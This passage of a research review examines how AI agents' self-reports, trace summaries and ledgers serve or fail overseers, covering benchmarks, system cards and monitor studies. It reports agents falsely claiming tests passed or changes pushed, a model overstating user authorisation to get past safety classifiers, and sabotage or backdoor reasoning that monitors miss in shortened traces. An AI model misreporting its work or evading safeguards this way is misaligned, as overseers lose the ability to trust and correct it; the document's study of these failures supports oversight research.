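In an invented example, an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run the tests. Its log lists read, read, edit, read, edit. The agent never ran the tests, so the log contains two of the three planned steps and divergence is 1/3. The table shows the scores for three reports the agent could write.

| Report | Steps | Found in plan | Found in log | Drift | Omission |
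|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I edited the program and ran the tests." | edit, run | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| "I read the settings and edited the program." | read, edit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "I edited the program and read it again." | edit, read | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The first report is the dangerous one because it presents a planned test as a completed one. Real logs contain similar cases. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only run text searches on the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log had no push command.

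Across 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero and 38.7% of drift scores were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose as agents diverged further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). The median was negative when agents carried out the whole plan in order. When they departed furthest from it, their reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

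The formulas themselves produce part of this pattern. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log, so the drift score cannot be positive, whatever the report contains. More generally, the highest possible drift is divergence times the number of plan steps, divided by the number of report steps. In the invented example this is 1/3 × 3/2 = 0.5, the score of the first report.

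The ceiling therefore rises as agents depart further from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the effect. They could estimate how much it contributes to the correlation by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and measuring how much of the correlation remains. Until then, the individual examples are better evidence that agents report planned steps as completed ones than the correlation is.

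The scores also depend on a model that identified the plan steps. A hand check confirmed about 81% of the steps it identified. A second model, which judged whether the log supported each claim, failed its hand check, so the study draws no conclusions from its judgements.

### What developers' system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test of honesty in coding summaries. The model receives a prewritten transcript of a coding session with failures that a user would probably overlook, such as tests that did not pass, followed by an open-ended prompt to summarise its work. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems 3.7% of the time. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6% for that model, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet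 4.6.

These rates are much lower than those in OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 misled readers in 75% of its incomplete reviews. The prewritten transcript records the failure, so a careful summariser can find it. A file that an agent never opened leaves no entry, so the agent has to notice that something is missing. Recent models may have become good at reporting recorded failures without getting much better at reporting gaps. Alternatively, models may report more honestly on work they did not do themselves, as with the prewritten transcript. The published rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

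Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also covers everyday use. Claude screened 886 coding sessions that used a late version of Mythos 5, looking for mistakes a competent employee would not make. The most frequent was stating an unverified guess as fact, with 41 instances. Because a model did the screening, the count probably includes mainly conspicuous cases.

Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Smyth and colleagues quote this admission and note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. OverclaimBench tested both models.

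Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. It also describes rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. When it did so, the model misdescribed the user's instructions rather than its own work, and an overseer would need the original request to notice.

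Later models may fail differently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that this model, released in November 2026, sometimes stops before a long task is finished. The model may end with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, more often at lower effort settings. OverclaimBench would probably count such a list as an admission, since the overseer can see from it that the work is incomplete.

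### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, "I reviewed all 240 files" may score better than "I reviewed 87 of 240", and training would then discourage models from disclosing unfinished work. Overclaiming could also arise without a grader being fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, finishing a task and claiming to have finished it always occurred together in training. Models would claim work they hadn't done only later, on tedious tasks.

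OverclaimBench does not test either explanation. OpenAI provided some support for the first when it attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. No one tested the same models without the training, so this figure does not show whether it had an effect. The training may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one.

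Lost context is another possible cause, since an agent may forget what it has done. Smyth and colleagues chose file collections small enough to fit in every proprietary model's context window, and the largest took up 76% of the smallest window. An agent could still lose track during a long run, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Forgetting is a poor explanation for an agent that opened one proof and claimed to have reviewed 240. It is more plausible when subagents did the reading, or when compaction had replaced the agent's earlier steps with a summary.

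The agent might also just write carelessly. Careless errors should go in both directions, so some agents that had read every file would report having read only some of them. OverclaimBench cannot show whether this happened, because it labelled as complete every run in which the agent read all the files, without checking what the agent claimed. Counting such underclaims would help distinguish carelessness from a bias towards apparent success.

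Agents sometimes describe what they expect to find instead of what is there. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the proofs with a planted error and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one that lacked one. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one on the page, but they have not established this. The error can be explained without a reward for apparent success, and also without lost context, since the model had only one file to read.

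An experiment could separate some of these causes by asking the agent, before it writes its report, to list the files it has opened. If the list is correct and the report still claims a complete review, the agent had not lost the information. If the list is wrong, forgetting or confusion is more likely. Asking for the list might make agents more careful, so the experiment would also need runs without that request.

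### A self-report compared with another model's summary

An overseer could have an uninvolved model summarise the same log. That model has no work of its own to present as finished, and it takes a fresh look at evidence the agent may have misread. In the database example, the agent was mistaken about its own code and repeated the mistake in its report. Another model reading that code might have noticed that the routine discarded the commands.

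The agent also has some advantages, since it may be able to explain why it skipped a file even if the log does not record the reason. The agent's own remarks in the log can still mislead an uninvolved model. None of the three studies had a second model summarise the same logs, so they do not show which kind of summary is more accurate, or by how much.

Overseers can check some claims with a script. OverclaimBench detected unopened files by comparing the tool results with the files in the folder, and a similar script could check whether an agent ran the tests or pushed its changes. But a script cannot settle whether a fix works under real conditions. In the plugin example, the log contained a test that had really passed, and someone still had to recognise that it did not cover the real program.

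## Calls, incidents and reasoning traces summarised for supervisors

Researchers have tested how well AI models summarise records of customer calls and security incidents that people, not the models, handled. AI providers also summarise their models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Only the traces record what an AI system did, so applying the findings about calls and incidents to agents' logs is an inference.

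### Comparing a call with its summary

Companies use summaries of customer calls to judge staff, track complaints and pass cases between employees. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compared 2,500 real call transcripts with summaries by 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

A summary of a call can be unbalanced even if every sentence in it is accurate. The study calls such distortions operational biases and sorts 15 kinds into five classes.

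| Class | What the study compared |
|---|---|
| Content | Details such as names and dates; topics; solutions; repetition |
| Structure | Part of the call; length of each turn; order of events |
| Speakers | Customer or employee; what the employee did |
| Style | Complexity of the language; hesitations; politeness |
| Feeling | Sentiment; shifts in emotion; urgency |

GPT-4o labelled each turn in a transcript and each claim in its summary, for example as positive or negative in sentiment. Software worked out simpler labels, such as who was speaking. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then calculated two measures for each kind of bias:

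fidelity gap = ½ × the sum, over all labels, of |share in the transcript − share in the summary|

coverage = labels found in both ÷ labels found in the transcript

In an invented example, the customer and the employee each take half the turns in a call, but 80% of the summary's claims are about the employee and 20% are about the customer. The gap between these proportions is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, on a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap. Coverage is 100%, because both speakers appear in the summary.

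These measures treat the transcript's proportions as the ideal, which is debatable. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and the average summary was about one twenty-fourth the length of the transcript. Few supervisors would want a summary that short to give hesitations and greetings their full share. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the differences between summary and transcript do any harm.

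### More about the problem, less about the help

On average, the summaries covered 53.7% of the kinds of detail in a call, such as dates, amounts of money and case numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet covered 71.0% and GPT-4.1 nano 44.7%. A summary that kept one of five dates would get full credit for dates, so the share of individual details lost may be higher than the paper's description of nearly half. If models drop file names and times from an agent's log as often, an overseer will have trouble finding the relevant entries.

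The models consistently gave too much space to negative sentiment, the customer's problem and the early part of the call. They gave too little to the employee's efforts to build rapport and the concrete steps the employee told the customer to take. A supervisor would read mostly about what went wrong, which could make good work look worse than it was.

This result can be consistent with the browser audit, in which news summaries usually toned negativity down. The audit graded each summary as a whole, while this study measured the share of claims with each label. Leaving out small talk increases the share of complaints even if the summary words each complaint more mildly.

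The largest fidelity gap, 0.73, was for the order of events. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models frequently alter the chronology. But the labels for this measure also include events that the summary omitted or added, and the average does not separate these from events that it moved. Some of the gap may therefore come from omissions that any short summary would make.

Some of the other figures are unreliable because the paper's main results don't match its detailed results. For example, average coverage of urgency is 92.5% in one set and 19.1% in the other. The figures for kinds of detail do match, but the overall averages need caution because they include the inconsistent measures.

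The speech-recognition software that produced the transcripts also made errors, about 11 per 100 words. The study treated each transcript as the source record, so it did not look for these errors. A supervisor who checked a summary against the transcript would miss them too, since finding them requires the recording.

General quality scores were a poor indicator of what a summary had lost. GPT-4o rated every summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 4.85, although its summaries covered less than half the kinds of detail in the calls. Length was a better indicator, as models that wrote shorter summaries tended to have larger gaps (correlation 0.72).

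### Asking for a more balanced summary

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt to correct the imbalances they had found and tried it on nine of the models. Among other things, they asked the models to draw on all parts of the call, include the customer's positive remarks, keep dates and case numbers, and avoid strengthening or weakening emotions. Average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the average gap shrank by about a tenth.

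Most of the models also wrote longer summaries, which would tend to raise coverage regardless of the prompt. But summaries from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stayed almost the same length and still gained 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the instructions seem to have had some effect beyond making summaries longer.

GPT-4o's quality ratings fell by 0.28 points on average. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this as a sign that such ratings miss improvements in balance. Alternatively, some of the summaries may have got worse. Irrelevant information lowers the rating, and the prompt called for material that many readers would consider irrelevant, including meaningful interjections such as "hmm".

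### Security incidents at Google

After a security incident, a company needs a summary for the affected teams, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write this summary. The study involved 18 Google security analysts and 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023.

The source record was a ticket in which analysts noted evidence, theories and actions as they worked. Such a ticket can contain statements that later turn out to be wrong. An agent's log can have the same problem if the agent tries an explanation and then drops it.

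The researchers removed the final summary from each ticket and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a new one. Fifteen of the analysts read tickets and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. The summaries were labelled only A and B, in random order. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The table also shows how often they criticised the model's summary for leaving out important details or for factual errors.

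| Incident | Preferred the human summary | Model left out details | Model made factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

The last two columns count comments on comparisons, so they don't give the share of summaries with a fault. On average, each incident came up in about four comparisons. The analysts were explaining a preference and had no list of errors to look for, so they may not have mentioned every fault.

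Some errors made an incident seem less serious than it was, and others made it seem more serious. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, although the malware's first stage had run. Another implied that a compromised machine was running a machine-learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was. A third left out that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used an exposed key.

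Several summaries invented follow-up work. One stated that a project's owner was improving security, and another that the team was working with a manufacturer, but neither was true. Inventing a remedy is particularly risky in a report to a supervisor, who may close the case as a result. The prompt may have encouraged these inventions by asking what "was done or is being done" about the incident and what the next steps were. It also told the model to stick to facts, and the study did not test which instruction mattered.

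The prompt probably also caused some of the omissions, since it asked for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates. Analysts then complained about missing technical details. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also old by late-2026 standards, and a current model would probably make fewer factual errors.

In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the model's summary as more complete than the human one. They found factual problems in human summaries only nine times (4%). One analyst complained that a human summary contained "many hallucinations", apparently believing that a model had written it.

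### Editing a model's draft

In the next stage, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and produced another 75 by editing the model's drafts. They reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17, and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

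This result does not show that the drafts caused the improvement. As Kramer and colleagues note, analysts may have written the originals under time pressure during real incidents. The 67 new summaries written from scratch would have been a fairer comparison, because analysts wrote them under the same conditions as the edited drafts, but the two judges did not compare them.

Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey, seven preferred editing drafts and five preferred working alone. Those who disliked the drafts mostly objected to the effort of checking facts. One analyst valued writing the summary as a last check that the investigation had followed every lead and answered the original questions. If a model writes the summary, the supervisor still receives one, but the investigator may skip that check.

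### What a reasoning trace leaves out

A reasoning trace may leave out part of the model's computation, and a summary may leave out part of the trace, so a reader of the summary can miss both.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why traces are useful despite the first loss. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. To carry out a longer chain of dependent steps, a model has to use the text it has already written as working memory. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the trace, and people can usually understand it. For example, models that exploited flaws in a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

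Some reasoning can take place inside the model's layers and never appear as text. A trace could therefore contain only harmless-looking steps while the model works out the harmful ones internally. On easier tasks the model may not need a trace at all, and what it writes down depends on its tendency to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues warn that further training could weaken this tendency, and that models with new designs might not reason in words.

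Giving an overseer the full trace would not recover this missing reasoning. It would only prevent the second loss.

### Summaries shown in place of traces

People who run a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi-K2.6, on their own machines can read the whole trace as ordinary text, but customers of the largest American providers generally cannot. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning readable traces to developers, and instead provided a heavily condensed summary or nothing. Panfilov and colleagues also found that the hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries shown to users.

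If a reasoning model summarises its own trace, the summary is a self-report and may have the same faults as coding agents' reports. A separate model may misinterpret the trace. In both cases the provider decides what the summariser should leave out, and a reader without the trace cannot check the summary.

### How a monitor copes with shortened traces

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, tested what happens when a monitor reads a condensed trace. They trained OwlSight, a small model, to read a trace and a description of what to look for, then answer yes or no. The description can be specific, such as whether the monitored model leaked a particular email address, or broad, such as whether it violated anyone's privacy.

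DeepSeek-V4-Flash shortened each trace by removing redundant explanation. It had to keep the final answer, the facts and numbers, and every step the answer depended on. OwlSight then judged the full and shortened versions with the same settings.

The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% would score 72 out of 100. The table gives results for six of the eleven categories.

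| Behaviour | Specific, full trace | Specific, shortened | Broad, full trace | Broad, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 83.9 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Privacy violations | 76.0 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 93.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Giving in to user pressure | 74.7 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Hallucination | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| Deception | 39.8 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 36.8 |

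The paper's overall average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5 with specific descriptions and from 66.8 to 60.8 with broad ones. These falls may be overstated, because the scores for full traces differ between the main and detailed results. The detailed results, which cover ten categories, imply average falls of only 2.6 and 1.3 points.

Scores for sabotage and privacy fell by 7 to 12 points, which matters more to an overseer than the averages. Yan and colleagues suggest that the evidence for these behaviours may depend on the detailed structure of the reasoning. In one of their examples, a model working on code wrote that it needed to "insert a subtle condition" as part of a backdoor. If the answer to the user's question did not depend on that line, a summariser might drop it as a detail.

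A lower score could mean that the monitor missed more sabotage, raised more false alarms or both. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a reviewer may never see sabotage that the monitor missed.

The test was probably easier for the monitor than reading a provider's summary would be, because the shortened traces had to keep all the essential reasoning and a summary written for customers might leave out much more. But Yan and colleagues tested only OwlSight, which was trained on full traces. A monitor trained on summaries, or a larger model, might perform better.

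### Providers' reasons and outside evaluators' needs

Providers hide reasoning traces partly to protect their intellectual property, because competitors could train their own models on the traces. Panfilov and colleagues also mention that traces can contain private information from users, details of how a model decides to refuse requests, and harmful information left out of the model's answer.

Korbak and colleagues add a safety argument against publishing traces. If customers could read them, a provider would face pressure to train the model to produce traces that look safe, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. The model might then learn to leave out its real reasons, which would make the first loss worse for everyone, including the provider's own monitors. A summary could relieve this pressure, since the provider can tidy it and leave the trace alone. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation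 on whether to show traces to users.

These are reasons not to publish traces, but they are weaker reasons to withhold traces from outside evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential. Those evaluators may need the originals because a summariser that leaves out harmful content to protect the public may also leave out the passage in which the model planned something harmful.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Reasoning traces can help with monitoring and investigation. Yan and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of an incident in which its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, monitoring the agents' traces would have alerted its security team more than a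 day before the breach. OpenAI could run that analysis because it had the traces, whereas an outside investigator with only summaries would have had to trust that the summaries included the warning signs.

Trust in the company running an AI system is a weak basis for regulation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, argues that assessments of these methods should not assume the company will cooperate. A company with something to hide could have its summariser leave it out.

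As a compromise, providers could give evaluators full traces for a random sample of sessions, along with the summaries customers saw. The evaluators could then measure how often the summaries omit something important, and in which direction they drift. The evaluators would need to choose the sample themselves, because a provider could avoid the worst cases.

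## Ledgers and evidence graphs built from agent logs

Many of the rewrites described so far lost or changed something their readers needed, but rewrites designed for later checking can do better. In tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, a model judged agents' conduct about as accurately from a short ledger alone as from the full log, and sometimes more accurately. Other researchers reorganise the log but keep its original wording. Anthropic summarises summaries so that a small staff can review a very large number of conversations.

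### A record written before the rule

Nagarajan and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule for agents, such as one that lets them email only people the user has mentioned. The model that writes the ledgers is not given a policy, so a company can write a new policy later and use existing ledgers to check stored trajectories against it. The monitor, which they call the reader, is given only the ledger and one policy, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a small open model, served as both the ledger writer and the reader.

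The researchers compared two kinds of ledger. A narrative ledger describes every action in chronological prose, with its targets, amounts and outcome, and has a target length of about 1,100 tokens. A structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of the actions that changed something, a count of operations and the limits the user set.

The 900 test trajectories came in equal parts from three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena covers office work such as email, calendars and payments, and in half of its trajectories the agent also completed a hidden side task. The other two cover customer service, τ-bench for airlines and shops and τ²-bench for a telecoms company. In the main tests, a script checked the tool results to determine whether each trajectory broke each policy. The correct answers therefore did not have to be judged by a model, but this method works only for policies about actions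 that leave a checkable entry in the log.

Some policies forbid a single action, such as a purchase. Others describe the forbidden action in everyday words, without naming the software tool. The hardest policies require the reader to combine facts, such as an email's recipients and the addresses in the user's messages. The telecoms benchmark has no policies of this last kind, which leaves eight sets.

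The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "12B" and "31B" give the reader model's size in billions of parameters. The ledgers are all narrative ledgers.

| Policies | Ledger, 12B | Trajectory, 12B | Trajectory, 31B | Script's extract, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
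| Office, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| Office, reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| Office, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| Airline and shop, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| Airline and shop, reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| Airline and shop, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| Telecoms, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
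| Telecoms, reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

For the 12B reader, ledgers were significantly better than trajectories in four sets: the office policies that combine facts, the single-action and reworded policies for airlines and shops, and the reworded telecoms policies. The difference was not significant in the other four, which does not prove that the two were equally good there.

On the office policies that combine facts, the 12B model reading ledgers also beat the 31B model reading trajectories. Most of its lead comes from one policy, which bans emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. On that policy, the 12B model scored 0.840 with ledgers and 0.591 with trajectories, while the 31B model scored 0.630 with trajectories. On the other three policies, the 12B model's scores with ledgers and with trajectories were within about 0.04 of each other.

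### Why a shorter text can work better

A ledger should contain only information from the trajectory, so its advantage probably comes from being easier for the reader to use. Its shorter length is part of the reason. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the reader the full action log along with the ledger, the score on office policies that combine facts fell from 0.777 to 0.691.

The 12B model also did better at rereading when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding. After the researchers excluded answers that hit the output limit, they found no significant difference between this method and the ledger. The writer may therefore help mainly by making such a list in advance. A frontier model might not need that help, but the policy tests didn't use one as a reader.

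The ledger reader responded to the policy's terms, not only to suspicious behaviour. In 50 pairs of policies, a small edit reversed the correct verdict, for example by moving a spending limit from just above the amount spent to just below it. The ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of these pairs. Reading trajectories, the 12B model did so in 60% and the 31B model in 92%. In 50 other pairs, where the edit should not have changed the verdict, the ledger reader got both versions right in only 74%, compared with 86% for the 12B model reading trajectories.

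The 31B model with trajectories did better than the 12B model with ledgers, both on the office policies about single actions and on the airline and shop policies that combine facts, which require counting orders or adding up payments.

A simple script that listed each tool call with details such as addresses, amounts and dates was often better still, giving the 12B reader the highest score in four of the eight sets. It used about 3,100 tokens for seven checks of an airline or shop trajectory, compared with 13,700 for a narrative ledger. The script had an advantage on that benchmark because it could read details of the agents' tool calls that half of the trajectories did not show to the models. Even so, its extract scored no better than chance on the benchmark's policies that combine facts. A script is therefore a good choice for rules about single actions if the log records their details,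 but a poor one for rules that require arithmetic across several actions.

### How many checks justify a ledger

A ledger costs tokens to write and saves tokens at every later check. It becomes cheaper than rereading when:

number of checks > cost of writing ÷ (cost of checking the trajectory − cost of checking the ledger)

On the office benchmark, the writer reads 29,966 tokens and produces 1,894, for a total of 31,860. A check uses about 30,050 tokens with the trajectory and 2,100 with the ledger, so the ledger saves 27,950 tokens per check. Dividing 31,860 by 27,950 gives 1.14, so the ledger reduces total token use from the second check onward. The table shows the same calculation for all three benchmarks.

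| Benchmark | Writing | Checking the trajectory | Checking the ledger | Result | Cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 31,860 | 30,050 | 2,100 | 1.1 | Second check |
| Airline and shop | 5,157 | 4,237 | 1,224 | 1.7 | Second check |
| Telecoms | 5,297 | 3,919 | 1,690 | 2.4 | Third check |

After eight checks of an office trajectory, the ledger has cost 48,800 tokens in total and rereading 240,400, about five times as much.

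These figures count all tokens equally, although providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes. If a written token costs four times as much as a read one, a telecoms ledger pays for itself only at the fifth check. The saving also depends on rules arriving one at a time. When another test put ten policies in a single request, rereading was about as accurate as using ledgers and cost about the same.

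### What a ledger has to keep

A ledger writer and a general text compressor keep different information, though both work without access to the reader's questions. Nagarajan and colleagues tested several ways of shortening 100 office trajectories, using the policies about single actions. LLMLingua-2 is a general text compressor.

| What the 12B reader received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.882 |
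| Full trajectory | 0.881 |
| Narrative ledger, cut off at 1,600 tokens | 0.818 |
| Concise summary | 0.743 |
| LLMLingua-2, four times a ledger's length | 0.739 |
| LLMLingua-2, a ledger's length | 0.513 |

When generic compression programs shortened agent logs to the length of a ledger, the reader could only guess whether an action broke a rule. According to the researchers, this is because such programs are not designed to keep the recipients, amounts and file names that decide the question.

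The concise summary is closer to what overseers usually read. The same writer model produced it when prompted for a short factual account of the user's request and the agent's actions. Its lower score suggests that asking for every action and its details matters, although part of the gap comes from the summary's shorter length.

Ledgers lose details too. Narrative ledgers recorded the recipient, amount or file with its action for 71% of the 611 office actions that involved one, while structured ledgers did so for only 30%. Most of these details were lost when the writer merged repeated actions into a count. One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line without the amounts, so nobody could use it to check a spending limit.

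Invented values seem to have been less of a problem. A script matched 82% of the names, amounts and other values in the narrative ledgers to their source trajectories. The researchers checked ten of the unmatched values by hand, and all ten were script errors, such as reading "$850M" as $850. They did not check the other 1,793.

### When the evidence was not in the ledger

Ledgers did much worse on 159 trajectories in which agents operated a computer. A 12B reader looking for sabotage scored 0.896 with the trajectories and 0.770 with narrative ledgers. Most of the text in these trajectories, and much of the evidence, was in file contents and command outputs. Adding the agent's state-changing actions and their results to structured ledgers raised the score from 0.743 to 0.855, but the reader then had to read 14,900 tokens, nearly as many as the 16,800 in an average trajectory.

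Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 sabotage cases that the reader caught from the trajectory but missed from the structured ledger. In eight, the ledger lacked the evidence. In six, the ledger included the evidence but the reader overlooked it. The other six were missed for various reasons, and in some of them the researchers could not find the harmful action in the log. A better ledger writer would therefore fix only some of the misses.

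Narrative ledgers also worked poorly for two policies about the content of messages. One forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else, and the other forbade transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. The 12B reader averaged 0.559 with narrative ledgers, close to chance, and 0.685 with trajectories. A ledger may record that the agent sent an email, and to whom, without recording what the email said. Two Claude models labelled the trajectories, and a researcher settled their disagreements.

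Some ledgers also left out who had acted. In the telecoms benchmark, customers can change settings on their own phones, and a rough automatic count found that 237 of the 300 narrative ledgers mentioned a customer's action without attributing it. One policy forbade the agent to turn on roaming. In 14 trajectories that complied with this policy, the ledger mentioned a change to roaming without saying that the customer had made it. The reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of those 14, and in none of the other 247 compliant trajectories.

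An agent might also try to keep evidence out of the ledger. The researchers inserted four fixed messages into trajectories, one of them a false statement that the user had approved the action, and found no significant effect on detection. They did not test agents that adapt to the writer. They recommend keeping the trajectories and having a person read the original before any decision with serious consequences.

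### A graph made of original excerpts

Sun and colleagues avoid rewording the record at all. Their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph takes excerpts from an agent's history or from the code it produced, and rearranges them for a monitor. A program without a language model builds the graph in three steps:

1. It cuts code into statements, and an agent's history into paragraphs and tool calls with their results. Each excerpt keeps its original text and location.
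2. It groups excerpts that belong to one activity, which the researchers call a behaviour. In a history, a behaviour consists of the user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
3. It groups behaviours by task or by function, and links related groups. For example, it links a function to the functions it calls.

For an agent's history, the program then shows all the behaviours, task by task. For code, it ranks the files by how well they match the written requirements, and the monitor chooses which to open. The program shows the relevant functions in those files and the functions directly linked to them. The monitor has to work out what the excerpts mean, but it can trace each one to its source.

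To test the graph, the researchers built AgentMonBench, which has three parts with 100 cases each:

- SpecGAP removes requirements from a document while leaving the code that implements them. The monitor has to notice what the document no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to the code in each case, so that it departs from the document but still passes the existing tests. One change makes an evaluation accept similar answers where the document requires exact matches.
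- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection behind two of the studies of coding agents' reports. Each session stops just before the user objects to something, and the monitor has to identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to check.

Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers.

### Gains by model and task

The table shows how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, the graph added compared with giving the monitor the original code or history. "Decision" measures how well the monitor identified or described the problem, as judged by two models. "Evidence" measures whether the monitor pointed to the right lines or log entries, as scored by fixed rules.

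| Monitor | SpecGAP decision | SpecGAP evidence | SilentSwap decision | SilentSwap evidence | FeedbackTrace decision | FeedbackTrace evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.6 | +11.3 | +2.0 | +5.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +11.7 | +15.3 | +2.0 | +20.6 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.9 | +6.8 | 0.0 | +20.7 | +1.3 | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 | +13.1 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
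| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.4 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +23.0 | +6.5 | +6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +9.5 | +18.9 | +2.5 | +12.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | +6.4 | +10.6 | +4.0 | +12.6 | +8.5 | +6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.5 | +8.3 | +3.2 | +14.8 | +7.5 | +6.0 |

The graph improved every evidence score, but some of the gains are small. In FeedbackTrace, a 3-point gain means three more sessions out of 100. In SilentSwap, the graph improved monitors' scores by an average of about 15 points for finding the changed code and about 3 points for explaining the change.

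Even with the graph, no monitor scored above 52 for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace. Sun and colleagues examined three monitors' failures and found that the relevant log entries had been in view every time. In the two parts that use code, the evidence was also in view for most failures. But in 10% to 24% of the failures there, the monitor had opened the right file and the program had not shown the relevant lines, so a selection of accurate excerpts can still omit something important.

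The graph usually reduced false alarms as well. Across 100 sessions, half of which contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 with the graph caught 54% of the sessions that did, up from 46% without it, and wrongly flagged 16% of those that did not, down from 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but also flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no attention, so its warnings would do little to help an overseer choose what to read.

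The researchers also had the coding agent Codex do five research tasks, once with and once without using the graph to review its own work. In one task, Codex without the review reported that a check of an online service had passed, although the check had only reused a stored response. With the review, Codex reported that it had not verified the live connection. With only one run of each kind per task, these cases illustrate what the graph can do but not how often it would help.

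### Layered summaries of everyday use

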